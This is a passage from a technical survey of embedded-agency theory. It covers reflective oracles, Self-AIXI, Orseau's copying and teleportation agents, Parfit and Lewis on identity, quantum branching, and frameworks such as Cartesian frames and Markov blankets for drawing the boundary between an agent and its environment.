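Reflective oracles also solve an older problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player to give positive probability, or a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, which is the realizability assumption applied to games. Each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so the class of strategies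 must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

Small classes with this property exist. One example, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, some strategy in the class is a best response. The class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. According to Leike and colleagues, only small toy examples of such classes were known until reflective oracles provided a large one.

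In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A player loses if the opponent can predict their move, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bayesian players with the reflective class come close to equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. In repeated matching pennies, they end up choosing almost at random if they care little about future rounds. The 2016 paper had claimed a similar result, but Wyeth and colleagues say that it neither stated nor proved the result fully correctly. The earlier result also required all players to know that the others were Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

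A grain of truth does not guarantee that players will learn to play well if they don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in a game of matching pennies. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But their dogmatic priors make them expect disaster if they depart from their current policies, so neither ever tries anything else, although both consider the true environment possible.

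Players who use Thompson sampling do better because they keep exploring. For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that such a player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. These strategies are limit computable. But the players learn only about situations that arise, so their plans for other situations may stay poor. The proof by Wyeth and colleagues also requires the initial weights to sum to 1. AIXI's weights 2^−K(ν) sum to less than 1, and normalising them is not straightforward.

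These results seem to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the rewards of a game such as matching pennies change by small random amounts, rational players almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player chooses at random only if both options have exactly the same value, and a random change almost certainly makes the values unequal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also create exact ties, because it determines how to distribute the probability left over from non-halting machines.

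The reply removes the contradiction, but it depends heavily on the oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they distribute this probability differently. Every probability distribution, however complicated, is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. A player whose opponent uses a different oracle may therefore have no candidate that describes the opponent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest that this may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A single agent that predicts itself has less of a problem, because it can use one oracle for both its self-model and its model of the environment. The convergence results should hold even if nothing in the real environment consults an oracle, as long as the environment is in the class, which contains every computable environment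 whose percepts never stop.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will act perfectly in every later cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent without this assumption, called Self-AIXI. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it has a mixture of possible policies that it updates from its own actions. In each cycle it chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as this mixture predicts. It predicts its future choices instead of searching through them, and this replaces most of AIXI's planning.

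Suppose that action 0 brings a reward of 0.6 now and nothing in the next cycle. Action 1 brings nothing now, but lets the agent get a reward of 1 in the next cycle by choosing action 1 again. AIXI chooses action 1 because it assumes that it will do so again. Self-AIXI multiplies the later reward by the probability it assigns to choosing action 1 again. If it considers both choices equally likely, action 1 is worth only 0.5, so it chooses action 0. It would choose action 1 if that probability were above 0.6.

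The agent can gain this confidence from its own history, in which it regularly takes the better action. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain conditions. One is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers, which is realizability applied to the self-model. Their paper doesn't provide a class of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

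The agent must also be "reasonable off-policy", a condition on its behaviour in situations that its own choices never lead to. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition technical and slightly unnatural, and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The example suggests why the theory needs such a condition. An agent that always takes the 0.6 never sees what it would do after investing, so its doubts about itself may persist.

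Self-AIXI also keeps one mixture for its policy and another for its environment. It can learn that it tends to cooperate, but it can't use this to predict whether a copy of it will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues therefore classify it as still separate from its environment.

### One model of self and world

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with a single mixture over universes, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Like joint AIXI, their agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as after percepts, but unlike joint AIXI's, its hypothesis class includes universes with agents of its own kind. They construct this class in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists.

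Like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, such an agent cannot evaluate an action that it is certain not to take, because the probabilities of what would follow are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty": the mixture must give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the hypothesis with the coin tosses is that universe.

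This requirement ensures that the probabilities are defined, but not that they are accurate. An agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds, and is almost certain to do so again, evaluates defection mainly using the hypotheses that gave defection the highest probability. Its experience of cooperating may provide little evidence about those hypotheses.

The main theorem about behaviour reflects this limit. If the true universe is in the class, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. Their behaviour then approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, including those about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes may still be false. Two similar agents may therefore keep cooperating, which Nash equilibrium rules out for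 a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation may depend on a false belief about what would happen if one of them defected. The agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions.

### Actions from outside the model

In all these theories, the agent's hypotheses may cover its behaviour, but its choice of action still comes from outside them. In reflective AIXI, as in AIXI, actions are inputs to the environment. Meulemans and colleagues' agent predicts its own actions, but when it plans, it replaces these predictions with a policy π of its choice. As in AIXI, the probability of a history is then the product of the action probabilities given by π and the percept probabilities given by the mixture over universes. Each action counts as evidence in the mixture, but the planner still has complete control over π.

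The planner may therefore ignore a correct prediction of the self-model. Suppose in one universe an anvil hits the agent's computer, and all its later actions are 0. When the agent plans, it replaces those zeros with the best available actions, as if the computer still worked. An agent that planned only one step ahead, and relied on its self-model for the rest, would keep the zeros and count the lost reward. With a joint model, it could also learn about this danger by watching similar robots break, which AIXI can't do. But the convergence theorems don't guarantee that it would learn in time. They cover only the history that occurs, and the agent needs correct beliefs about the accident before it happens.

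## Which future agent is the same agent after copying or branching?

AIXI's formula adds up rewards along one string of percepts, so it applies only if the agent has exactly one successor in every cycle. Copying breaks this condition. Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and has one cycle left. Action 0 brings a reward of 0.6. If the robot takes action 1, an operator copies its program and memory to a second robot, then the copy gets a reward of 1 and the original gets 0.

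To evaluate action 1, the formula needs the probability of each percept that might follow it. But both percepts follow with certainty, and the probabilities of different percepts can't add up to two. Action 1 is worth 1 if only the copy's reward counts, so the robot should take it, but it is worth 0 if only the original's reward counts. Averaging the two rewards gives 1/2, which makes action 0 better, while adding them gives 1, which makes action 1 better.

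A designer who assigns probability 1/2 to each percept is adding an assumption about how much each robot's reward matters, because both robots exist after the copying, whereas only one result of a coin toss does. AIXI's definition doesn't single out one robot as the successor either. It doesn't require a lasting individual, so any machine that receives the full history and applies the same formula can serve as the next AIXI, and after the copying both robots qualify.

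### Agents in slots

*The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIXI's theory to environments that can copy and delete agents. A slot is a place, such as a computer, that holds and runs one agent's program. At the start, only slot 1 contains an agent. Each cycle then has three stages:

1. Every agent sends an action to the environment.
2. The environment copies agents between slots. An agent stays where it is only if the environment copies it to its own slot, and a slot that receives no copy becomes empty.
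3. The environment sends an observation, which determines the reward, to every agent that now exists.

The agents don't see their slot numbers, the copying or each other's actions. Two copies of an agent have the same history up to the copying, after which their histories may differ. The framework's optimal agents need environments in which agents never interact, so none of them has to predict another agent as powerful as itself.

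Even if an agent knows the true environment, it isn't obvious what it should maximise. Orseau lists many possible definitions of its future observations. They could be the observations in its present slot, those of its first copy, those of all its copies, or those of the copies with the lowest reward. They could also be the observations in slots 2, 3, 5 and so on, moving through the prime numbers in order. Orseau studies three agents in detail.

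The copy-centred agent considers all its copies and gives them equal weight. It can't give each copy a weight of 1, because the total might be infinite. For example, if every agent doubles each cycle and the discount reduces the value of rewards by a tenth each cycle, the total weight of the rewards in cycle t would grow like 1.8^t. Orseau calls the equal weights an arbitrary choice. The weights also depend on whether the copies are made at once or in stages. Three copies made at once get 1/3 each, but if the environment makes two copies and one of them splits in the next cycle, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

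The static slot-centred agent considers only the observations in one fixed slot, like someone who wants to maximise the balance of a particular bank account. The dynamic slot-centred agent estimates which slot it is in and then considers only that slot. If n agents have the same history in a deterministic environment, the dynamic agent gives each of their slots a probability of 1/n.

This estimate complicates planning. Suppose the dynamic agent knows that it is in slot 1, and that the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 and show both copies the same thing. Before the copying, it cares only about slot 1. In the next cycle, the agent in slot 1 will no longer know which slot it is in, so it will act partly for the benefit of slot 2. The present agent has to allow for this when it plans.

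### Two ways to teleport

Orseau's companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, describes two environments in which these agents choose between two actions. In both, an agent that takes action 0 stays in its slot and receives a reward of r. In the cut-and-paste environment, action 1 moves the agent to the next slot, where it receives R. In the delayed-deletion environment, action 1 puts a copy in the next slot, and the copy receives R. The original stays in its slot with a reward of 0, and the environment deletes it one cycle later.

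| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy, then delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, knows the environment | Teleports if R > r | Teleports if R > r · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Slot-centred (either kind), knows the environment | Never teleports if r > 0 | Never teleports if r > 0 |
| Ordinary AIXI, after suitable experience | Teleports if R is clearly larger than r | Teleports if R is clearly larger than r |

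The fraction in the table comes from a calculation. Let γ be the discount factor per cycle, and V the value of teleporting at every opportunity. Half the weight goes to the original, which gets nothing, and half to the copy, which gets R and can then continue in the same way. So V = ½(R + γV), which gives V = R/(2 − γ). Staying forever is worth r/(1 − γ). Teleporting is therefore worthwhile only if R is more than 11 times r when γ = 0.9, and more than 101 times r when γ = 0.99.

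This result is strange because both procedures end with a single agent in the next slot. Delayed deletion is worse for the agent because a copy that exists for only one cycle takes half the weight at every teleportation. After ten teleportations, the surviving line of copies has a weight of about 1/1000. If only copies with a future received weight, delayed deletion would be no worse than cutting and pasting.

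AIXI accepts the lower reward for a different reason. It has no knowledge of slots and learns only from its history. Any agent that gets the offer again descends from copies that received R each time, so its history contains a reward of R after every teleportation, and it never expects to be the agent that the environment deletes. The original learns otherwise when it receives a 0, but the environment deletes it after one more cycle. Agents that survive ordinary risks become overconfident in the same way.

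Orseau illustrated the problem in a 2014 talk. You fall asleep in a grey room, and a machine duplicates you. The left copy wakes up in a blue room and gets $100,000. The right copy goes to a red room, where it dies painlessly. Suppose you have gone through this on 1,000 nights, without payment, and have always woken up in the blue room. Your memories of those nights don't show that you can safely accept the deal. Everyone who is alive to consider it has the same memories, so they are no evidence that tonight's right copy will be somebody else. Orseau also asks whether you would still accept if the left copy went to the red room and the right copy to the blue one.

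A slot-centred agent that has to learn its environment may answer such questions by habit. It considers only environments that have kept it in its slot so far. Suppose r and R are equal and somebody forces the agent to follow a fixed policy for a long time. This rules out most environments in which the policy would remove the agent from its slot, but leaves some in which any other action would. Changing its behaviour would gain the agent nothing and might remove it from its slot, so it keeps teleporting or staying, whichever it has always done.

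The result about habit assumes that the agent considers only environments with copying and delayed deletion. Under the same restriction, a copy-centred agent that has to learn its environment acts exactly like one that knows it. Orseau expects that either agent would act like AIXI if it considered every computable environment, as AIXI does, because its observations contain no information about the copies.

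### Parfit's division and Lewis's two persons

Both experiments have counterparts in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Orseau cites. Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. A later model doesn't destroy the body but damages the heart, and the traveller can talk to the replica for a few days before dying.

Orseau calls agents that care about a slot "locationist" and agents that care about copies of their information "contentist", and holds that an agent's identity is defined by how it plans its future. On this view, the designer of an artificial agent determines its identity by writing its value function. The view doesn't settle which value function to write, and the philosophical debate is useful for making that choice.

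Parfit's main case is a division, in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. Parfit (1993) argues that identity is one-to-one, so one person can't be identical with two different people, but that what matters in survival need not be one-to-one. The original person's relation to each patient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, he argues, so identity can't be what matters. According to the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit thinks what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause, which he calls relation R.

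Parfit's argument supports the copy-centred agent over the slot-centred ones, since relation R can hold between one agent and several successors. But it doesn't determine how much weight each successor should get. If each successor contains all that matters, the weights could be 1 each or 1/2 each, and these choices lead to different actions in the two-robot example.

David Lewis accepted that relation R matters, but wanted to keep the ordinary view that identity matters too. He proposed that there were two persons all along, who shared a body and mind before the division, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Parfit objected with a case in which one of the two, C₁, dies soon after the division while the other, C₂, lives on for many years. Before the division, C₁ wanted to survive, and he doesn't get what he wanted if somebody else survives instead.

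Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that C₁ could not have wished for his own survival alone. Before the division, one brain does the thinking for both persons, so every thought belongs to both. The closest they can come to the ordinary wish is either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis attributed the first, weaker wish to them, because the stronger one is unfulfilled for C₂ as well as for C₁, yet C₂ clearly has what matters. He also described an imaginary insurance scheme that records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new brain if you die. Anyone who would be satisfied with this scheme has the weaker wish.

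Lewis's point about shared thoughts carries over to AIXI. Before the copying there is one history, so the policy can choose only one action, which has to serve both successors. The two wishes also correspond to value functions. Under "at least one of us", the agent counts only its best-rewarded copy, and in the delayed-deletion environment it teleports whenever R > r. Under "all of us", it counts only its worst-rewarded copy, and never teleports if r > 0. The copy-centred agent's equal weights lie between these two. The decision depends on the agent's wish and is the same whether we count one person or two before the copying.

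Lewis's argument for the weaker wish is plausible for survival but less plausible for reward. An agent that counts only its best copy would let any number of other copies fare badly if that gave the best one a small gain. Many people who would accept the insurance scheme would refuse this arrangement.

### Finding the observer

Copying can also leave an agent uncertain which of two identical robots it is, even if it knows everything about the world. Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of the universe is incomplete unless it also specifies the observer's location.

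His most extreme example is the string formed by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A very short program prints it. The string contains every finite sequence of bits, so it contains a complete description of our universe if a finite one exists. But predicting anything with it requires knowing where in the string to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as specifying the universe directly.

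Hutter therefore judges a theory by the total length of two programs. Program q generates the universe, and program s picks out one observer's experiences from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, the best is the one with the smallest

length(q) + length(s).

The binary-number theory has a tiny q but an enormous s. For ordinary physics, s is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so the Sun's place in a list of them takes about 75 bits. It takes 3 more bits to pick out the Earth among eight planets and 33 to pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that, which is still 16,000 bits. A theory with a vast universe can therefore be better than one that puts the observer at the centre, because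 its simpler laws save more bits than the longer address adds.

AIXI's candidate environments can have the same two parts, a simulated world and an instruction for reading the percepts of one agent in it. Each candidate then produces a single string of percepts even if its world contains many copies of the agent, and the universal weights determine how much each copy counts. In the two-robot example, suppose the instruction for finding the copy is one bit longer than the one for finding the original. The original then has a weight of 2/3 and the copy 1/3, so action 1 is worth 1/3. If the copy's instruction is 20 bits longer, perhaps because the second robot has a long serial number, action 1 is worth about a millionth.

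UDASSA, a proposal from internet forums, uses the same idea to assign a probability to being each possible observer. Algorithmic idealism goes further by starting from the observer's experiences, without assuming an outside world.

Description length supplies the weights missing from the formula, but these weights are hard to accept as a measure of what matters. A robot's serial number can affect them, even though it has no bearing on the value of the robot's experiences. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine U, and experience before the copying can't correct them, because both candidates predict the same history up to that point.

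Hutter's pairs of programs also resemble Lewis's persons. Each pair describes one observer from beginning to end, so a robot that will be copied corresponds to two observers with the same early experiences. Lewis's reply to Parfit counts against treating the weights as the robot's uncertainty about which of the two it is. If the observers share every thought before the copying, the word "I" in those thoughts can't refer to a different observer for each of them. After the copying, each robot has its own thoughts, so the question "which one am I?" has an answer.

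### Copying and moving quantum states

An agent with a quantum memory faces a different problem, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying that memory if its state is unknown. The proof takes two lines. Suppose that an operation U copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit in the state |0⟩. Quantum operations act on each term of a superposition separately, so

U|+⟩|0⟩ = (U|0⟩|0⟩ + U|1⟩|0⟩)/√2 = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

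but two copies would be |+⟩|+⟩ = (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

Given a qubit in the state |+⟩, the device produces an entangled pair instead of two qubits in that state. It still copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, which is why we can copy ordinary data. Anyone who knows that a qubit is in the state |+⟩ can also prepare another.

Quantum teleportation moves an unknown state without copying it. Suppose Alice has a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, and she and Bob share the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Alice makes two compatible measurements from the Peres–Mermin square, Z₁Z₂ and X₁X₂, on her two qubits and sends Bob the results, which are two ordinary bits. If Z₁Z₂ gave −1, Bob exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩ on his qubit. If X₁X₂ gave −1, he then reverses the sign of |1⟩. His qubit is now in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

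All four combinations of results have probability 1/4 whatever α and β are, so Alice learns nothing about the state. Her two qubits end up in one of four entangled states, none of which depends on α or β. In Orseau's terms, quantum teleportation is always cut and paste. Delayed deletion is impossible for an unknown quantum state because it requires two copies to exist for one cycle. Teleportation could move a quantum agent of this kind, but nobody could duplicate it or keep a backup.

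### Does self-measurement destroy identity?

Perrier and Bennett argue that quantum mechanics also threatens the identity of a single agent over time. A classical agent in state s can read out some fact f(s) about itself and still have s. Its later state therefore corresponds one-to-one to its earlier state, and it can return to that earlier state by discarding the reading. A quantum agent that measures itself generally can't go back. For example, a 0/1 measurement can turn both |+⟩ and |−⟩ into |0⟩ with the result 0, and the original state can't be determined afterwards. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the observation that would confirm the agent's identity also irreversibly changes the agent.

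The mathematics is correct, but the comparison pairs a lossless classical operation with a lossy quantum one. Classical readings can be lossy too. Reading a bit in the magnetic-core memories of early computers erased it, so the machine had to write it back. Some quantum readings are lossless, such as a 0/1 measurement of a memory qubit that is in either |0⟩ or |1⟩, which reveals the qubit's state without changing it.

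Like the early computers, an agent can also measure its quantum memory and then prepare the same state again, if its classical records describe how it prepared that state. The argument applies only to agents that store something important in a quantum state they have no description of. It doesn't affect an agent with a purely classical memory, even if that agent works in a quantum laboratory.

Even for these agents, identity probably doesn't require a one-to-one correspondence between earlier and later states. People forget most of what they experience, and a robot that deletes old camera images can't recover them, but we don't usually conclude that the person or the robot has been replaced. A one-to-one correspondence isn't enough for identity either, because encrypting a robot's whole memory and throwing away the key preserves the correspondence but leaves nothing that behaves like the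 robot. Parfit's relation R is a better criterion for both cases because it requires only enough continuity of memory and character. A measurement that destroyed a large part of the agent's quantum memory could disrupt this continuity, just as a hard disk failure could.

Perrier and Bennett also point out that if two identical particles in a quantum agent change places, their joint state stays the same except possibly for its sign, so no measurement can track which particle is which. This is a good reason not to base an agent's identity on its particular particles. Slots avoid this problem because a slot is a location, and Perrier and Bennett grant that the qubits in a computer have ordinary addresses. They also acknowledge that the practical consequences depend on how engineers build the agent and correct its errors.

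### Averaging over branches

In the many-worlds interpretation, an agent that measures a qubit in a superposition has a successor in each branch. This looks like copying, and Orseau describes an environment that produces the same branching by copying agents. In every cycle, it copies each agent to two slots and shows one copy a 0 and the other a 1. After t cycles there are 2^t agents, each with a different t-bit string in its history. An agent in this environment can't distinguish it from a single world with a fair coin. The copy-centred agent also gives any policy the same value in both environments, because it gives each copy half the weight.

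The Born rule gives the quantum coin in Frauchiger and Renner's argument a weight of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 after heads and 0 after tails. The average reward is 1/3 with the Born weights and 1/2 if each branch has equal weight. On the many-worlds view both results occur, so it is unclear why the Born weights should matter to the agent.

In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer based on decision theory. He argued that a rational agent who believes in many worlds should maximise expected utility, with Born weights in place of probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace developed the argument further. We can see the central idea in a simplified version:

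1. If the coin shows tails, the agent measures another qubit, which splits this branch into two equal ones. There are now three branches, each with the amplitude 1/√3.
2. The agent has no reason to favour any of three branches with equal amplitudes, so each should get a weight of 1/3.
3. The additional measurement doesn't affect any reward, so it shouldn't affect the value of the bet. The original bet is therefore worth 1/3.

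An agent who counts branches would reject the third step, because the measurement creates another successor with no reward. But a measurement that has no effect on anyone's reward would then lower the value of the bet from 1/2 to 1/3, which is a difficulty for branch counting. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, also refers to an argument that branch counting would be incoherent even if the number of branches were exactly definable.

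The same weights can be derived in other ways. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) mentions a proof by Hugh Everett, who originated the many-worlds interpretation. Everett's proof shows that if branches have weights, and further branching preserves the total, these weights must be the Born weights. The proof determines the size of the weights but doesn't explain why an agent should care about them.

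Critics have also attacked Deutsch's argument directly. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), lists their objections, which include circularity and the existence of other reasonable strategies. In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace replied to one group of critics that the flaw they found disappears if we assume the many-worlds interpretation from the start. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) questions the analogy with ordinary decisions under uncertainty. In an ordinary bet only one result happens, so a bad result that doesn't happen harms nobody.

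If every result happens, a bet resembles a division of goods among several people, and it isn't irrational to care most about the worst-off among them. Suppose the agent could have a guaranteed reward of 0.3 instead of the coin. The coin's Born average is 1/3, which is more than 0.3, but an agent that cares most about its worst-off successor would take the 0.3. Deutsch and Wallace need an axiom that excludes this preference. Such an axiom is reasonable for ordinary bets, but the dispute is about whether it is still reasonable when all the successors exist.

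AIXI's formula needs no change if Deutsch and Wallace are right. It already multiplies each reward by the probability of the percept, and these probabilities are the Born weights. An AIXI in a branching world would therefore act the same as one in a world where only one result occurs. If the critics are right, the formula still gives an action, but maximising the average is only one of several possible preferences.

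The Born weights also don't resolve the case of the two robots. If an operator copies a robot whenever the quantum coin shows heads, the original and the copy are in the same branch and share its weight of 1/3. Quantum mechanics doesn't determine how to divide this weight between them, so the designer still has to choose.

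## Is the boundary between agent and environment a fact or a choice?

Under AIXI's definition, the designer decides where the agent ends. The designer supplies one list of symbols for actions and another for percepts, and whatever turns actions into percepts is the environment. A robot's physical parts don't determine this boundary. The actions could be the signals from the computer to the motors, or they could be the movements of the arm, in which case the motors would belong to the agent.

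Once we have drawn a boundary, whether the agent inside it is separate in AIXI's sense is a fact. If a strong radio signal can flip bits in the memory of the computer running the agent, then something other than a percept is changing the agent, and a boundary around the computer does not separate the agent from its environment. A metal case that blocks the signal would restore the separation. But several boundaries may pass this test, and no boundary passes it in Orseau and Ring's model, where the environment computes the agent.

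### One world, several frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies different ways of dividing the same world into an agent and an environment. A Cartesian frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns an outcome to every pair. We can write a small frame as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

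Suppose a robot has one program that drives its wheels to the left or right and another that opens or closes its gripper. A ball lies on the left or the right, and the robot picks it up if it drives to the correct side and closes the gripper. If the agent is the whole robot, the matrix is:

| Whole robot | Ball on the left | Ball on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Drive left and close | Ball | Nothing |
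| Drive right and close | Nothing | Ball |
| Open (either side) | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row stands for two options, because Garrabrant and his co-authors treat options with identical outcomes as one. If the agent is only the gripper program, the wheels belong to the environment:

| Gripper program | Wheels and ball on the same side | Wheels and ball on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Ball | Nothing |
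| Open | Nothing | Nothing |

Both matrices describe the same world, in which the outcome is a function f(x, y, z) of the gripper x, the wheels y and the ball z. They differ only in whether we group y with x or with z. But the whole robot has a successful option wherever the ball is, while the gripper program has none if the wheels have gone to the wrong side. So what the agent can do depends on the frame.

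Garrabrant and colleagues call the gripper program a subagent of the robot. An agent can also become a subagent of its earlier self by giving up options, such as by committing never to drive left. They can therefore describe one agent before and after a commitment as two related frames.

If we exchange the rows and columns of a matrix, the result is also a Cartesian frame. The ball is then an agent that "chooses" where to lie, and the robot is its environment. The theory assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, so it cannot exclude this frame. To exclude it, we need a way to tell agents from other things.

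### Markov blankets

One proposal, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, defines the boundary statistically, as a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. An animal's sense organs and muscles might form such a blanket. AIXI's history also has this property, because once we know all the actions and percepts so far, knowing the hidden state of the environment doesn't help us predict the next action.

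But many things that are not agents have Markov blankets too. One example is a row of ten dominoes in which each one usually, but not always, knocks over the next. If we know whether the fifth has fallen, we learn nothing more about the last five from the first four. The fifth domino is therefore a Markov blanket, but nobody would call the last five dominoes an agent. The sixth domino is also a Markov blanket, so the statistics don't determine a single boundary either.

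Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made the general objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations in a statistical model. Treating one as the physical edge of a living thing requires assumptions beyond the mathematics.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests where such assumptions could come from. It treats Markov blankets as redescriptions that become meaningful only after a living organisation has separated itself from its surroundings, partly by maintaining its own material. On this view, a bacterium's boundary would be a fact, because the bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane. The view doesn't help decide whether the boundary is a fact or a choice for a robot that neither produces nor repairs its parts.

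### Explaining behaviour by a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that we call something an agent when it is useful to explain it by beliefs and desires. To turn this into a calculation, they give each explanation a prior probability of 1/2 and apply Bayes' rule:

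P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability of the behaviour over many possible goals, and M_device is the average over many possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent usually takes a shortest path to one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

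| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of the minimum of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | Agent, if agents may change goals | 700 trillion to 1 |
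| The same path | Device, if each agent has one fixed goal | 1 trillion to 1 |

The last two rows use the same path and differ only in the list of permitted agents, which shows how much the result depends on the observer's assumptions. Neither explanation fits the random path well, and the method classifies it as a device mainly because there is no third option.

Orseau and colleagues describe a version that considers every computable device and weights each by its length, as AIXI does with environments. A program that plans towards a goal is also a device, so any agent can be described as a device by adding only the length of a planner. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore have a fixed upper limit, however long we watch. They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, which weakens this limit.

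Neither version can find the boundary of an agent, because both assume that somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that behaviour alone can mislead. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe looks as if it were minimising the flow of water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

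Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. It would also change sides if the ice usually carried it to the side it didn't choose.

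A further experiment makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind correctly identify all decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

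By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it will not adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to a program that has stopped learning and the process that trained it. The boundary of an agent can therefore extend into the past, to include people and machines that no longer interact with the thermostat or program.

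The result still depends on which variables we include in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in a model with explicit variables for the mouse's decision rule and the workings of its world, but not in essentially the same model without them. It instead proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness, based on how well we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal.

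The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the best prediction. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims for a high rating from the critic, so neither aims at the reward itself. A model that includes the critic's predictions therefore contains two agents, while a coarser model that omits them contains a single agent that maximises reward.

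*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains how both models can be right. A coarse model is valid if it faithfully summarises the causal relationships in the detailed one, and the single reward-maximiser meets this condition. The paper also notes that if constant goals are allowed, anything counts as an agent, because every action achieves a constant goal equally well. To exclude such cases, it requires the supposed agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances.

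### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from results like these. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that we can check each one only after making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

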